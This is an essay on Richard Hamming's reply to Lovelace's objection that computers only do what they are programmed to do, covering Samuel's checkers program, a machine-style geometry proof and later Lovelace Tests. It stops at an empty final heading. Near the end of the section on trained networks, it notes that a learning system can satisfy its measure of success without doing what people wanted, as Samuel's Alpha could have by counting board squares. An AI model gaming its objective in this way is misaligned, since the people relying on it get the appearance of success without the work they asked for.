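# Richard Hamming's answer to the claim that computers only do what they are programmed to do

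## The objection, and the lectures in which Hamming took it up

Lovelace's objection is the claim that a computer originates nothing and does only what people know how to order it to do. It is named after Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. Most people know the claim as the remark that computers only do what they are programmed to do. The American mathematician Richard Hamming (1915–1998) took up a version of it with his students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He asked them whether the same reasoning would also count against a human pupil, but declined to say whether machines can think.

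Hamming joined Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system, in 1946 and worked there for 30 years, mainly in mathematics. He is best known for error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a machine can find and repair mistakes. They were part of the work for which he received the 1968 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *MV4000 Hamming*, a catalogue entry for his course. After Bell he taught at the school, in Monterey, California, and based *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997) on his lectures there. Nearly all his students came from the armed services, about 15 percent of them from foreign ones. He told them that the course had no real technical content and was about style of thinking, and he chose to prepare them for the year 2020.

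Chapters 6 to 8 of the book deal with artificial intelligence and match three lectures that Hamming gave on 7, 11 and 13 April 1995. The school keeps the whole course online as *Hamming on Hamming*, which was the students' nickname for a course full of stories about his own work.

### Lovelace's sentence in its place

Babbage described the Analytical Engine in lectures in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of it in French two years later. Lovelace translated the account into English, and her version, *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, appeared in the journal *Scientific Memoirs* in 1843. She added seven notes of her own, lettered A to G, which were together about three times as long as the article.

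In Note G she set out, operation by operation, how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many mathematical series. She began by warning that people tend first to overrate what they find remarkable in a new subject, and then to undervalue what is really there once they discover their mistake. Her famous sentence follows: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths", and its job was to help people use what they already knew.

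This is a caution about one unbuilt machine, and Lovelace was bolder elsewhere in the notes. She thought the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between sounds in a form it could work on. In Note F she pointed out that the engine could solve a problem that nobody had yet solved, as long as people supplied the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the disturbances in its path, and their results disagreed on the sign of fourteen and matched exactly on only 101 of the rest. She allowed that some of the discrepancies might come from faulty observations, but said the engine would remove those that came from faulty calculation.

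A century later the British mathematician Alan Turing turned her remark into a named objection. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a test, the imitation game. He then answered a series of objections. "Lady Lovelace's Objection" is the sixth of the nine listed in North Dakota State University's *Notes on Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Part of Turing's reply to it was that machines often took him by surprise.

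Later retellings have broadened Lovelace's claim. EDSITEment's *Part 2. Two Schools of Thought. Turing vs. Lovelace* (2018), a teaching text from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, credits her with the view that no machine could ever think, and dates it to 1842, the year of Menabrea's French article. In the passage, Lovelace wrote about originating and anticipating, and did not mention thinking or learning.

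### Three claims in one slogan

The modern slogan packs together three claims, and the last two depend on a "therefore" that people seldom say aloud:

- Everything a computer does traces back to its program. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the subject of the next section, shows what this amounts to when a program alters itself through play.
- The programmer therefore knows what the computer will do. The test of this comes in the section on what programmers cannot foresee.
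- The computer therefore cannot learn or originate anything. The checkers program is the test case for learning. A computer's proof about triangles, in the section on originality, is the test case for originating.

A computer's behavior traces back to its program almost by definition, if "program" includes the data people feed in. This condition matters a good deal for a learning program, which changes its later behavior according to the results of its actions or the data it has received. Still, few people would dispute the claim, and the slogan gets most of its force from it. Someone who accepts the claim can easily feel that they have accepted the rest.

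People who prepare a program do not always foresee its results, and Note G contains a small example. Its published table for the Bernoulli numbers has the two terms of one division the wrong way round. An engine that followed the table exactly would have returned a wrong number. The error would have come entirely from the program, but the people who prepared it did not expect that result.

Lovelace herself held that the engine's work comes from its orders and that it originates nothing. She did not address learning, and her lunar example is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever writes the orders must know the results.

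### What Hamming's chapters contain

Hamming did not present his argument as a reply to Lovelace. He names her once in the three chapters, near the start of chapter 6, saying that she and Babbage "both considered slightly some of the limitations of computers". He then turns to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, whom he credits, among others, with beginning the real exploration of those limits in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The book's index has a single entry for Lovelace, with her name misspelled. Chapter 6 mentions Turing's test, which Hamming thought "in a sense evaded" the question of machine thinking, but not Turing's answer to Lovelace.

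The slogan also doesn't appear word for word in chapters 6 to 8, but two passages come close. In chapter 6, Hamming describes how Samuel's program improved at checkers, then anticipates the reader's reply: "Your immediate objection is there was a program telling the machine how to learn." At the end of chapter 7, he lists two "sticky points" that get in the way of the whole discussion. One is the belief that whatever a machine does "must be an algorithm and cannot be thinking", where an algorithm is a fixed procedure for getting a result. The other is about people. If human beings are molecules banging against molecules, he asks, what force lets their thinking and self-awareness change the molecules' paths?

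The objection about the checkers program is narrower than the belief about algorithms. Someone who makes it can admit that the program got better and deny only that the improvement counts as learning, since somebody else supplied the method. The belief about algorithms rules out thinking in anything that follows a procedure, however the procedure came about and however well it works. In both cases, Hamming challenges the inference that a machine cannot learn or think because it has a program. He says much less about whether programmers know what their programs will do.

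Hamming may have been more direct when speaking. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Hamming (1995) told the class on 7 April that his material was "somewhat different" from the book, though not very different. The abstract of that lecture is blunter than chapter 6 is at the same point. It identifies the underlying problem as the listener's ego, because people do not like to feel inferior to machines they have built. However, the slogan does not appear in that abstract or in those for his lectures of 11 and 13 April.

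The slides in the same archive are a poor guide to what Hamming said. They are dated 20 April 2003, five years after his death, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence I* (2003) says that he does not discuss the Turing test, although he does in chapter 6. The slides are more useful as evidence of what the students thought. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence III* (2003) has notes of a class discussion, probably the recorded one with later additions. One student held that a computer is limited by its programming and that more complex programs only give an illusion of thinking. Another thought that a computer cannot step outside the paradigms its programmer gave it, whereas people can. Evidently, something very like the slogan came to mind when a teacher put the question to a class of officers.

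### Why he made students argue both sides

Hamming cared about the question because he expected his students to become leaders. He warned that one who believed computers cannot think would be slow to use them, while one who took it for granted that they can would be likely to fall into "a first class failure". He concluded that his students could not safely hold either belief and had to decide for themselves to what extent machines can think.

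He gave examples of both dangers. For the doubters, he described a vehicle exploring Mars, where a signal might take 20 minutes or more to travel to Earth and back. If the vehicle passes between two rocks, turns, and the ground falls away under its front wheels, nobody can send advice in time, and backing up may not save it, so the machine must already have some degree of "intelligence". For the enthusiasts, he recalled the field's record of broken promises. Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years, but none had been by the time he wrote. They had also begun a General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve problems in any area using about five general rules plus the details of the case. When that disappointed, the proposal a decade later was for about 50 rules, then 500, and eventually 5,000 or more.

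Hamming also seems to have made people argue against themselves about machines to give them practice in tolerating ambiguity. In the book's last chapter, he names this tolerance as a trait of great scientists, who can believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. A scientist who believes too much in a field misses chances to improve it, while one who doubts too much gets nowhere. Hamming admitted that he had no idea how to teach this tolerance.

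Chapter 8, barely two pages long, is that exercise. In it Hamming asks for two discussions, one on whether machines can think and one on future uses of computers in the reader's own field. He reports that students were usually hostile to machines in the first discussion, though a little less so each year. Often someone opened by refusing to let their life depend on a machine, and he would ask whether they opposed pacemakers. When someone claimed that machines can never do what humans do, he replied that machines already do things no human can, and asked how sure the speaker was, for any clearly specified task, that machines could never do it. He added that "clearly specified" might just mean that somebody can write a program for it. He especially wanted students who were sure of one side to argue the other.

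To start the discussion he offered nine observations, which in condensed form are these:

1. If computers do not yet think, the reason may be that programmers are stupid.
2. Wanting to believe that machines can think does not make it true.
3. Samuel's checkers program "learned" from experience, so machines apparently can.
4. The computer's proof about isosceles triangles showed "originality", perhaps as much as the reader has ever shown.
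5. Try to imagine the shortest program that you would believe could think. By definition, no piece of it could think.
6. Remember the difference between logical novelty, a result not already implied by the starting assumptions and rules, and psychological novelty, a result that was implied all along but that nobody had seen.
7. Whatever your opinion, ask what evidence would show you that you are wrong.
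8. Thinking may be a matter of degree.
9. Thinking may lie in how a person or machine does something and not in what it does, although AI researchers have mostly looked at what it does.

The list somewhat favors the machines, but Hamming hedged the items that favor them most. He put "learned" and "originality" in quotation marks and qualified his conclusion about learning with "apparently." He had thought about the puzzle of the shortest thinking program every night for a year as he went to sleep, got nowhere, and decided that it was the wrong question. This led him to suspect that thinking is a matter of degree. His last observation even weakens his own best examples, because a program's victory at checkers does not settle much if what matters is how a thing is done.

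The question about evidence is hardest for anyone who holds Lovelace's objection. If having a program is enough to disqualify a machine, then nothing the machine does can count in its favor, and the objection is true by definition. Hamming heard this position stated openly at Bell Laboratories in the late 1940s, when an engineer with Jesuit training defined thinking as "what humans can do and machines cannot do". He suspected that many people hold the same view but word it less honestly. Enthusiasts have to answer the question too. In chapter 7 Hamming notes that they habitually blame each failure on the machine not being big or fast enough, and someone who can always give that excuse cannot say what failure would change their mind either.

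## Learning from experience: the checkers program and the taught student

Hamming's main evidence that a machine can learn is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), an electrical engineer at IBM. In Hamming's account in chapter 6, Samuel wrote a formula that rated positions by features such as kings, mobility and control of the center, and gave each a rather arbitrary weight. He copied the program, slightly altered one or more weights, and had the two versions play about ten games against each other. He kept the version that won more games, since it was probably better. The machine kept adjusting the same weights until it could find no further improvement nearby, then moved on to others, and repeated the cycle. Hamming says the resulting program was "certainly much better than was Samuel himself" and beat a Connecticut state champion.

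Hamming is right that the program improved through play. But Samuel's program learned far more from each game than it would have with the method Hamming describes, and the story about the champion is misleading.

### How the program learned

Samuel explained his method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). To choose a move, the program listed its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went further, up to 20, when a capture or an exchange was possible. It then scored the position at the end of each line and worked backward, assuming that it would always choose the move with the best score for itself and that the opponent would choose the one with the worst score for the program.

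The scores came from the scoring formula, a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = P + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

P is the piece advantage, which measures how far the program is ahead in pieces, with kings counting for more than ordinary men. Each t is a number, called a term, that compares the two sides on some other feature, and each w is the weight of a term. Samuel gave the program 38 terms besides P. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve.

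To learn, the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula during the game. At each turn it compared the score it had saved for the board at its previous turn with the score it got by looking ahead from the current position. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the terms that had counted in Alpha's favor should have had more weight. If the new score was lower, the terms that had counted against Alpha should have had more. Alpha kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these corrections and set the weights from these records. A term that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it.

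Samuel reasoned that the formula could correct itself because looking ahead makes up for some of its faults. Even a crude formula gives a better score when it is applied to positions several moves ahead than when it is applied to the current board. Alpha therefore adjusted its formula to bring its immediate score closer to the score it got by looking ahead. If the two scores always matched perfectly, scoring the current board would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

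Beta kept one formula for the whole of each game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program usually made a drastic change by cutting the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. The drastic change was meant for cases where small adjustments had led to a formula that every further small adjustment would make worse, even though a much better formula existed.

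Hamming's ten-game contests are a little like the contest between Alpha and Beta, but he leaves out the corrections within each game. In Samuel's first test, about 20 of the 68 moves in an average game led to changes in the formula, whereas Hamming's scheme would produce only one result from ten games.

### How well it learned

In the first test, a series of 28 games, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally. It won three of the first seven games but played extremely poorly. It won six of the next seven, though it still played rather badly. During the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs tried the program and called it "tricky but beatable". Samuel reports that by the end it was approaching the standard of "a better-than-average player", even though it lost five of the last seven games. He concluded that the learning was surprisingly fast but erratic.

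Alpha's results are a poor measure of this progress, because Beta kept receiving Alpha's improvements and became harder to beat. The opinions of the human players are better evidence, though informal. After several changes to the method, Samuel ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. He warned against a strict comparison with the first series, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the games. The learning looked much steadier, but after 28 games the program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

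Samuel also tried a simpler method, which he called rote learning. The program stored the positions it encountered along with their scores. When a position came up again, the program could use the stored score and in effect look further ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings, but its middle game barely improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. The program that adjusted its weights played weak openings but a good middle game. It is the better example for Hamming because it had to evaluate positions it had never encountered, which makes it much harder to dismiss as a filing system.

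Samuel's best-known claim is that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) also reports that the program beat its creator quite early on. Hamming's argument does not depend on this claim, since a pupil can learn a great deal without overtaking the teacher. But the claim does rule out the idea that Samuel had simply copied his own skill at checkers into the machine.

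### The Connecticut champion

In 1962, the program won a famous game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Nealey was described in an IBM publication as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a history by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on a later checkers program, Chinook. According to Schaeffer, however, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognized master had ever won it.

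The game was also less impressive than its reputation. According to Chinook's analysis, it was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, which gave the program a king for nothing. The program made a serious mistake on move 25, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won a six-game rematch by mail, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants in the world championship match and lost all eight.

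So Hamming's statement is true only in the sense that the program won one game against Nealey, who later became champion. Many others made the same mistake. *Arthur Samuel* (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, 1990), an obituary by two leading AI researchers, called Nealey the state champion and ranked him fourth in the nation. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now more carefully calls him a "self-described" master.

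The correction does little to weaken Hamming's argument, because a win over a strong player is not evidence of learning. Chinook became world champion in 1994, and by 2007 Schaeffer's group had proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. But according to American Scientist, Chinook's strength came entirely from a huge memory and fast calculation, so it is a much weaker example of learning from experience than Samuel's program, even though it played far better. The evidence for Hamming's argument is the two series of test games, which show that the same program played better after practice.

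### What Samuel put in

The program found its own weights, but Samuel set its goal by fixing the sign of the piece-advantage term, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and with practice it could only have learned "a better and better give-away game". He described the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

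Samuel did not tell the program which of the other terms mattered most, or even whether a high value was good or bad. After 13 or 14 games of the second series, the program had corrected many of the signs it started with. It could therefore correct its starting assumptions about how to win, but it had no way to test whether winning was the right aim.

The fixed term, which forced the formula to include the piece advantage, also prevented Alpha from learning a useless formula. Alpha's corrections rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, and Samuel noted that a formula could achieve this perfectly by counting the squares on the checkerboard, a number that never changes.

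The learning program was also limited by its list of terms, which it could promote, demote or reverse but never add to. Samuel conceded that a program ought to generate its own terms, but he had no satisfactory way to make it do so. Many of the terms he supplied were loosely related to ideas that checkers experts use. Others had little to do with normal checkers thinking, and he had found them more or less by accident. He could not define some of the experts' ideas well enough to program them.

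Samuel chose not to give the program the standard openings and other knowledge of technique that a human teacher would have passed on, because he wanted to study learning rather than build the strongest player he could.

### The comparison with the taught student

Hamming asks whether it isn't fair to say that the program learned from experience. To the objection that another program told it how to learn, he replies with the comparison with the taught student. His argument has five steps:

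1. The checkers program changed its behavior as a result of its experience, and it played better.
2. The objector says that this was not learning, because a person had supplied the method.
3. A student who starts a course in Euclidean geometry cannot do the problems. The teacher puts a program into the student, "poorly, to be sure", and by the end the student can do them.
4. If a supplied method disqualifies the machine, it disqualifies the student too.
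5. The objector must therefore accept that both learned, deny that either did, or find some other difference between them.

Unlike the program, the student brings a great deal to the first lesson, including language, memory and years of handling shapes. Hamming answers that a person is born with "a somewhat larger initial program" than a machine has when it leaves the factory. This makes the difference one of degree, but the argument depends heavily on the word "somewhat". He then asks whether readers can be sure that chance events have not merely "programmed" them through life.

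The comparison is rough in places. A geometry teacher passes on facts and worked proofs along with methods, whereas Samuel supplied a way of improving and left the program to practice, so the program is more like a pupil who works alone from a list of things to watch for. Hamming also uses "program" loosely when he applies it to teaching. A student has to interpret what the teacher says, and may misunderstand it, argue with it or stop listening. If "program" covers anything that shapes later behavior, people have programs by definition, and Hamming's conclusion follows from his choice of definition, as the Jesuit-trained engineer's did when he defined thinking as something machines cannot do.

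Hamming's comparison still answers the claim that computers only do what they are programmed to do, because the student's method also came from someone else. A critic may believe that the student understands geometry while the program does not understand checkers, or that the student could decide to study something else. Those may be real differences, but they don't concern who supplied the method. A critic who relies on them has dropped the original objection and now has to explain what understanding is or what counts as deciding.

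Herbert Simon made a similar argument in 1960, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman quoted it in *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first anthology of AI research. Simon thought it obviously true that computers can do only what their programs have them do, but denied that any of the usual conclusions follow from it. In his view, people can think, learn and create because biology gives them a program and experience changes it. If a computer ever does the same, it will also be because of its program.

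Simon is more confident than Hamming. He assumes that people think and that a program enables them to, so having a program cannot in itself prevent a machine from thinking. Hamming poses nearly all of this as questions and leaves readers free to conclude that the word "learning" means less than they supposed, whether they apply it to machines or to themselves.

### Samuel's reply, and the molecules

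Samuel himself is the strongest opponent of this view. In *Science* on 16 September 1960, he answered the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

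Samuel's own program fits this description fairly well. Getting ahead in pieces was his intention, and giving some other term a heavy weight was a subsidiary intention that the program reached by his rules. But the weights also depended on the games, and Samuel did not know in advance what the weights should be. "Put in" therefore has to include everything his rules would produce from the program's play, which is much more than he knowingly put in.

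Samuel accepted that machines learn. His 1959 paper is about behavior that people would call learning in a human or an animal, and he called it learning throughout. He also took seriously what computers might achieve. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had been right about the difficulty of some tasks but wrong to think them impossible. But he denied that machines have a will of their own. He and Hamming could therefore agree about the checkers program and still disagree about whether people are so different from it.

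Samuel evidently expected readers to reject both magic and the idea that human beings are mechanical. Hamming challenges the second rejection by asking what force could let thinking change the paths of the molecules in a person's body, and how a force that cannot move the molecules could affect anything in the real world. This is the old problem of free will in terms of physics. It supports the comparison with the taught student by making it harder to reply that people, unlike machines, have something in them outside the chain of causes.

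Hamming also cites the precedent of chemists, who long believed that only living things could make organic compounds. In the 1820s, however, Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a waste product of the human body, in the laboratory. Most chemists now believe they could in principle make any compound the body makes, but Hamming points out that they have no proof of this and never could have one. The precedent is a reason not to be sure whether living things have a special ingredient.

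Hamming leaves it to the reader to decide whether people are machines, which he calls a hard choice. He attributes the view that they are to "the hard AI people" and contrasts it with people's belief that they are self-aware, though they cannot devise a satisfactory test for self-awareness. He also asks whether physics is complete, noting that 90 to 99 percent of the universe was then thought to be dark matter, about which physicists knew only that it exerts gravity.

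The argument from molecules does not show that people have programs, let alone programs that improve with practice. A stone is also made of molecules and subject to physics, but it has no program and does not learn. Samuel's two options also leave out compatibilism, the view held by many philosophers that people can act freely even if physical causes determine everything they do. A compatibilist can accept that human actions are mechanical in Samuel's sense without calling the will an illusion, and can then ask what a machine would need to have a will.

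The comparison with the taught student shows that if being given a method of learning counts against the checkers program, it must also count against the student. It does not show that the program thinks, because a student's thinking may depend on something other than having learned by a supplied method. Hamming relies on readers already being sure that the student thinks. A reader could consistently conclude that neither the program nor the student really learns, though few people would say that of a student who has just passed geometry.

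### From a list of terms to a trained network

In 1959 Samuel mentioned another approach to machine learning, in which researchers would train a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments, but he did not pursue it. He thought it might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks people could build then were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. His own approach was far more efficient, but it required new programming for every new task.

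Early machine translation systems relied on dictionaries and grammar that people had supplied. The later statistical systems that American Scientist describes ignored grammar and even the definitions of words. They counted which words tended to occur together in large collections of bilingual text, such as the official documents of Canada and the European Union. The article compares this with the way children learn their first language, by listening and talking, without grammar books. A child learning to speak is a closer parallel to these systems than Hamming's geometry student is.

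Samuel had to give his program a list of features to look for, but a present-day neural network forms its own during training. Researchers have to examine the network afterward to work out what those features are. People design the network's general layout, choose or generate the training data, define a numerical measure of success, and write the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve that measure. Training sets the weights, which number in the billions in a large language model.

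This changes what it means to say that a computer does what it is programmed to do. In a hand-written program, a programmer can usually find the instructions that produce a particular behavior. The code that runs a neural network mostly specifies multiplications and additions, and two networks with identical code can behave quite differently because training gave them different weights. People still choose the measure of success, as Samuel chose the sign of the piece-advantage term. They can also make the mistake he guarded against and choose a measure that a network can satisfy without doing what they wanted. Alpha, for example, could have satisfied its measure with a formula that counted the squares on the board.

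## Originality: the triangle proof and what happens once the method is known

Hamming's main example to show that a computer can come up with something of its own, and not just learn as Samuel's program did, is a proof in school geometry. In chapter 7, he describes a program that proved classroom theorems. Its programmers gave it the famous theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles at its base are equal too. He calls the proof it produced "elegant, correct, and surprising".

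The theorem is the fifth proposition in the first book of Euclid's *Elements*. It has long had the nickname *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, apparently because it separated bright students from dunces. Euclid's own proof is quite complicated, as ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* explains, because he extended the two equal sides and drew more lines to form extra triangles. Later textbooks usually split the triangle down the middle and showed that the halves match. The proof in Hamming's story needs no extra lines. Label the corners A, B and C, with B at the top, so that AB and CB are the equal sides. Then compare triangle ABC with its own mirror image, CBA:

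1. Side AB of the first triangle equals side CB of the second, because the theorem assumes it.
2. Side BC of the first equals side BA of the second, for the same reason.
3. The angle between those sides is the angle at B in both triangles.
4. Two triangles that have two sides and the angle between them in common are congruent, meaning that they match in every respect. Euclid had proved this in the proposition just before.
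5. The angle at A in the first triangle corresponds to the angle at C in the second, so the base angles are equal.

In effect, the proof turns the triangle over and finds that it fits its own outline.

Hamming says that the people who wrote the program did not know this proof and that few others did, although it was in a footnote in his copy of Euclid. The program therefore seems to have shown originality, but he points out that the programmers had told it to try to prove the theorem directly and to draw extra lines only when it got stuck. He thinks more students would find the proof if they were taught geometry that way, and concludes that "in a sense, it was programmed in." He then returns to his comparison with the taught student, since a geometry course also teaches a method.

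The instruction to try a direct proof accounts for even more of the result than Hamming suggests. Without extra lines, the figure contains only one triangle. A program that looks for the two angles in a pair of congruent triangles can therefore only compare the triangle with itself, and it will find the proof as long as it treats ABC and CBA as a pair.

### Who found the proof

Hamming is less reliable on the proof's history than on its geometry. The proof goes back to Pappus of Alexandria, a Greek geometer who worked around AD 320. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, made fun of it in the nineteenth century by imagining Euclid's reaction: "Surely that has too much of the Irish Bull about it". (An Irish bull is a statement that comically contradicts itself.) ThatsMaths adds that at least one schoolchild gave Pappus's proof in an examination and was marked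 wrong.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1981 interview that he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". In the summer of 1956 he wrote down some general techniques for proving angles equal, pretended to be a machine following them, and arrived at a proof he had never heard of. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was impressed and recruited a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a real program. Gelernter had it working by 1959.

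It is not clear whether Gelernter's program ever found the proof. The mathematician Michael Deakin investigated the story, and his *From Pappus to today* (1990) cites both Gelernter's papers and the interview with Minsky. ThatsMaths, which relies on Deakin, concludes that people wrongly credited a computer with Minsky's rediscovery. According to the published interview, however, Gelernter later gave his finished program the theorem and it found Pappus's proof.

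Even if it did, Hamming was probably wrong to say that the people behind the program did not know the proof. Rochester had seen it before the program existed, and he and Gelernter published a paper on the project in 1958. The person the proof surprised was Minsky, who had no computer.

The story has changed in other ways as people have retold it. *Greek Geometry*, a text on a University of Illinois website, attributes the program to scientists at MIT who wanted it to discover theorems as well as prove them. Deakin begins with a passage by a writer who asks why none of the millions of children who learned the usual proof had apparently discovered the simple one. The case of the child who lost marks for it suggests that some may have. Deakin's references include a 1963 article by Hamming on the intellectual implications of computers, so Hamming may have been telling his version for 30 years.

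### What Gelernter's program did, and what is left of the example

Gelernter's program worked backward. To prove two angles equal, it listed statements that would prove this, such as that they were corresponding angles of congruent triangles. It made these its subgoals, looked for statements that would prove them, and continued until it reached a statement already given or proved.

Each stage produced about 1,000 subgoals, so the program checked them against a diagram and discarded those that were false in it, which left about five. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often leads to a solution but does not guarantee one. The diagram could not prove anything, but it kept the program from trying to prove statements that were visibly false. The program added lines to the figure only as a last resort, so Hamming was right about the order in which it worked.

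Hamming's example still supports his point, but less strongly. Minsky wrote some rules, followed them, and got a proof that he did not know and had not knowingly put into them. This is weaker evidence than a computer's output would be, because a mathematician following rules by hand may choose promising steps without noticing. But anyone can check that the rules lead to the proof, and Minsky's surprise does not depend on what Gelernter's program did three years later.

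### The paradox

Hamming was more interested in how people react when they learn how such a result came about. Once they know that a program exists, he says, they regard what it does as rote, even if it uses random numbers from the real world. But a machine needs a program to do anything, so he concludes that, given this attitude, no machine could ever demonstrate that it was more than a machine. In chapter 6 he describes the same reaction to tests of originality or creativity. People agree that a test is reasonable, but after someone writes a program that passes it, many decide that the test had a mechanical solution.

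The Jesuit-trained engineer, who defined thinking as something machines cannot do, at least made this rule explicit. Hamming and his colleagues replied that better machines and programs might shrink any difference the engineer could point to, and might eventually leave none. By the engineer's definition, people would then have stopped thinking, although nothing about them had changed. Hamming also criticized the definition of thinking as what Newton and Einstein did, because it would mean that most people cannot think.

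The chemists Hamming cites as a precedent were also slow to change their minds. He says most of them apparently still believed in 1850 that only living things could make organic compounds, decades after Wöhler had made urea in a laboratory.

The precedent is a good warning about how long people can hold a belief despite the evidence against it. However, chemists could compare urea from a laboratory with urea from a body and find that they were the same substance. The fact that Wöhler knew how he had made it was no sensible reason to deny that it was urea. Originality is harder to compare. If it is a property of the proof, Pappus and the machine are equal, apart from who was first. If it depends on how someone arrived at the proof, people are right to ask about the method.

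Experiments on art provide some evidence for the prejudice Hamming describes. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) discusses a study by Ragot, Martin and Cojean, who told participants that some paintings were by humans and others by AI. Participants gave slightly higher ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning to the paintings they believed were by humans. The effect on novelty ratings is odd, since a picture is equally new whoever made it.

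In Gajewska's own study, 46 people in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science tried to tell human art from images made by the AI system DALL-E 2. Under some conditions they did no better than chance, and they rated the two kinds about equally for aesthetic value. But the DALL-E 2 images came from social media posts by its developer, OpenAI, so people had already picked out good ones.

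People can think less of a result after learning the method without being prejudiced. A student who seems to have worked out a hard sum loses some credit if it turns out that they memorized the answer. Hamming objects to a standard that denies credit for any method if a machine uses it. He asks readers who deny that Samuel's program showed originality whether they can show that they have any themselves, and what test would distinguish them from a program.

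### Two Lovelace Tests

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test that comes close to making Hamming's paradox official. They named it the Lovelace Test. According to Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, a program passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output.
- The output comes from a process that the program can repeat, and not from a chance hardware error.
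- The designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

Minsky's imaginary machine fails the third condition because Minsky could explain every step. Nobody knows how Pappus found the same proof, and by this standard that would count toward his originality.

Riedl reports the criticism that no program can pass the test, because anyone able to build a program could also explain its output, given enough time. This applies even to a learning program, since the designer could work out what data had led to the result.

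Current neural networks make the third condition harder to apply. Their designers can explain the training procedure, but usually cannot say why a network chose one sentence over another. Whether the network passes depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. It could also pass this year and fail next year with the same output, only because researchers had learned more about how it works.

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, tests only what a program produces, not how it works. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets requirements for it. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The program passes if the evaluator agrees that the work is of the chosen type and meets the requirements. A referee rules out requirements that would be unrealistic for an average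 person, and the work need not be better than an unskilled amateur's. To compare programs, evaluators each add requirements until the program fails, and their results are averaged.

In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass, mainly because most needed someone to describe the story's world beforehand. Today's chatbots will write the story about the cat on request. But Lovelace 2.0 has no score at which a program counts as intelligent, so a skeptic can always add another requirement. The test avoids the paradox, because learning how the program works cannot change its score. For the same reason, it cannot settle the question for someone who thinks originality depends on how the work was made.

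### Who deserves the credit

Mark Halpern defends Lovelace's objection in an essay in The American Scholar (2020). He takes her to mean that a computer can do everything people know how to order it to do, and nothing else. In his view, then, computers keep achieving impressive things because people have become better at devising algorithms, while the computer does what it always did. He says that crediting a computer with thought because it produces what people produce by thinking is like supposing that there is an orchestra inside a CD player.

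This works well for the triangle proof. Minsky chose the techniques, and they led almost directly to the result, so crediting him seems natural. But the orchestra is a poor comparison, because the musicians had already played the music on the CD, whereas Minsky had never seen the proof. He knew how to organize a search but not what it would find. If writing the rules is enough to earn credit for everything that follows from them, then geometry teachers deserve credit for their students' proofs.

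Halpern also quotes a complaint by the computer scientist Martha Pollack that is very close to Hamming's paradox. Once researchers solve a problem, she said, people see the solution as "just another computer system". Halpern thinks people are right. He admits that nobody knows which features a neural network uses to recognize a cat in a picture, but he expects that once researchers find out, the network will turn out to be just more software. Hamming would presumably ask what finding would change Halpern's mind.

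### What is done and how it is done

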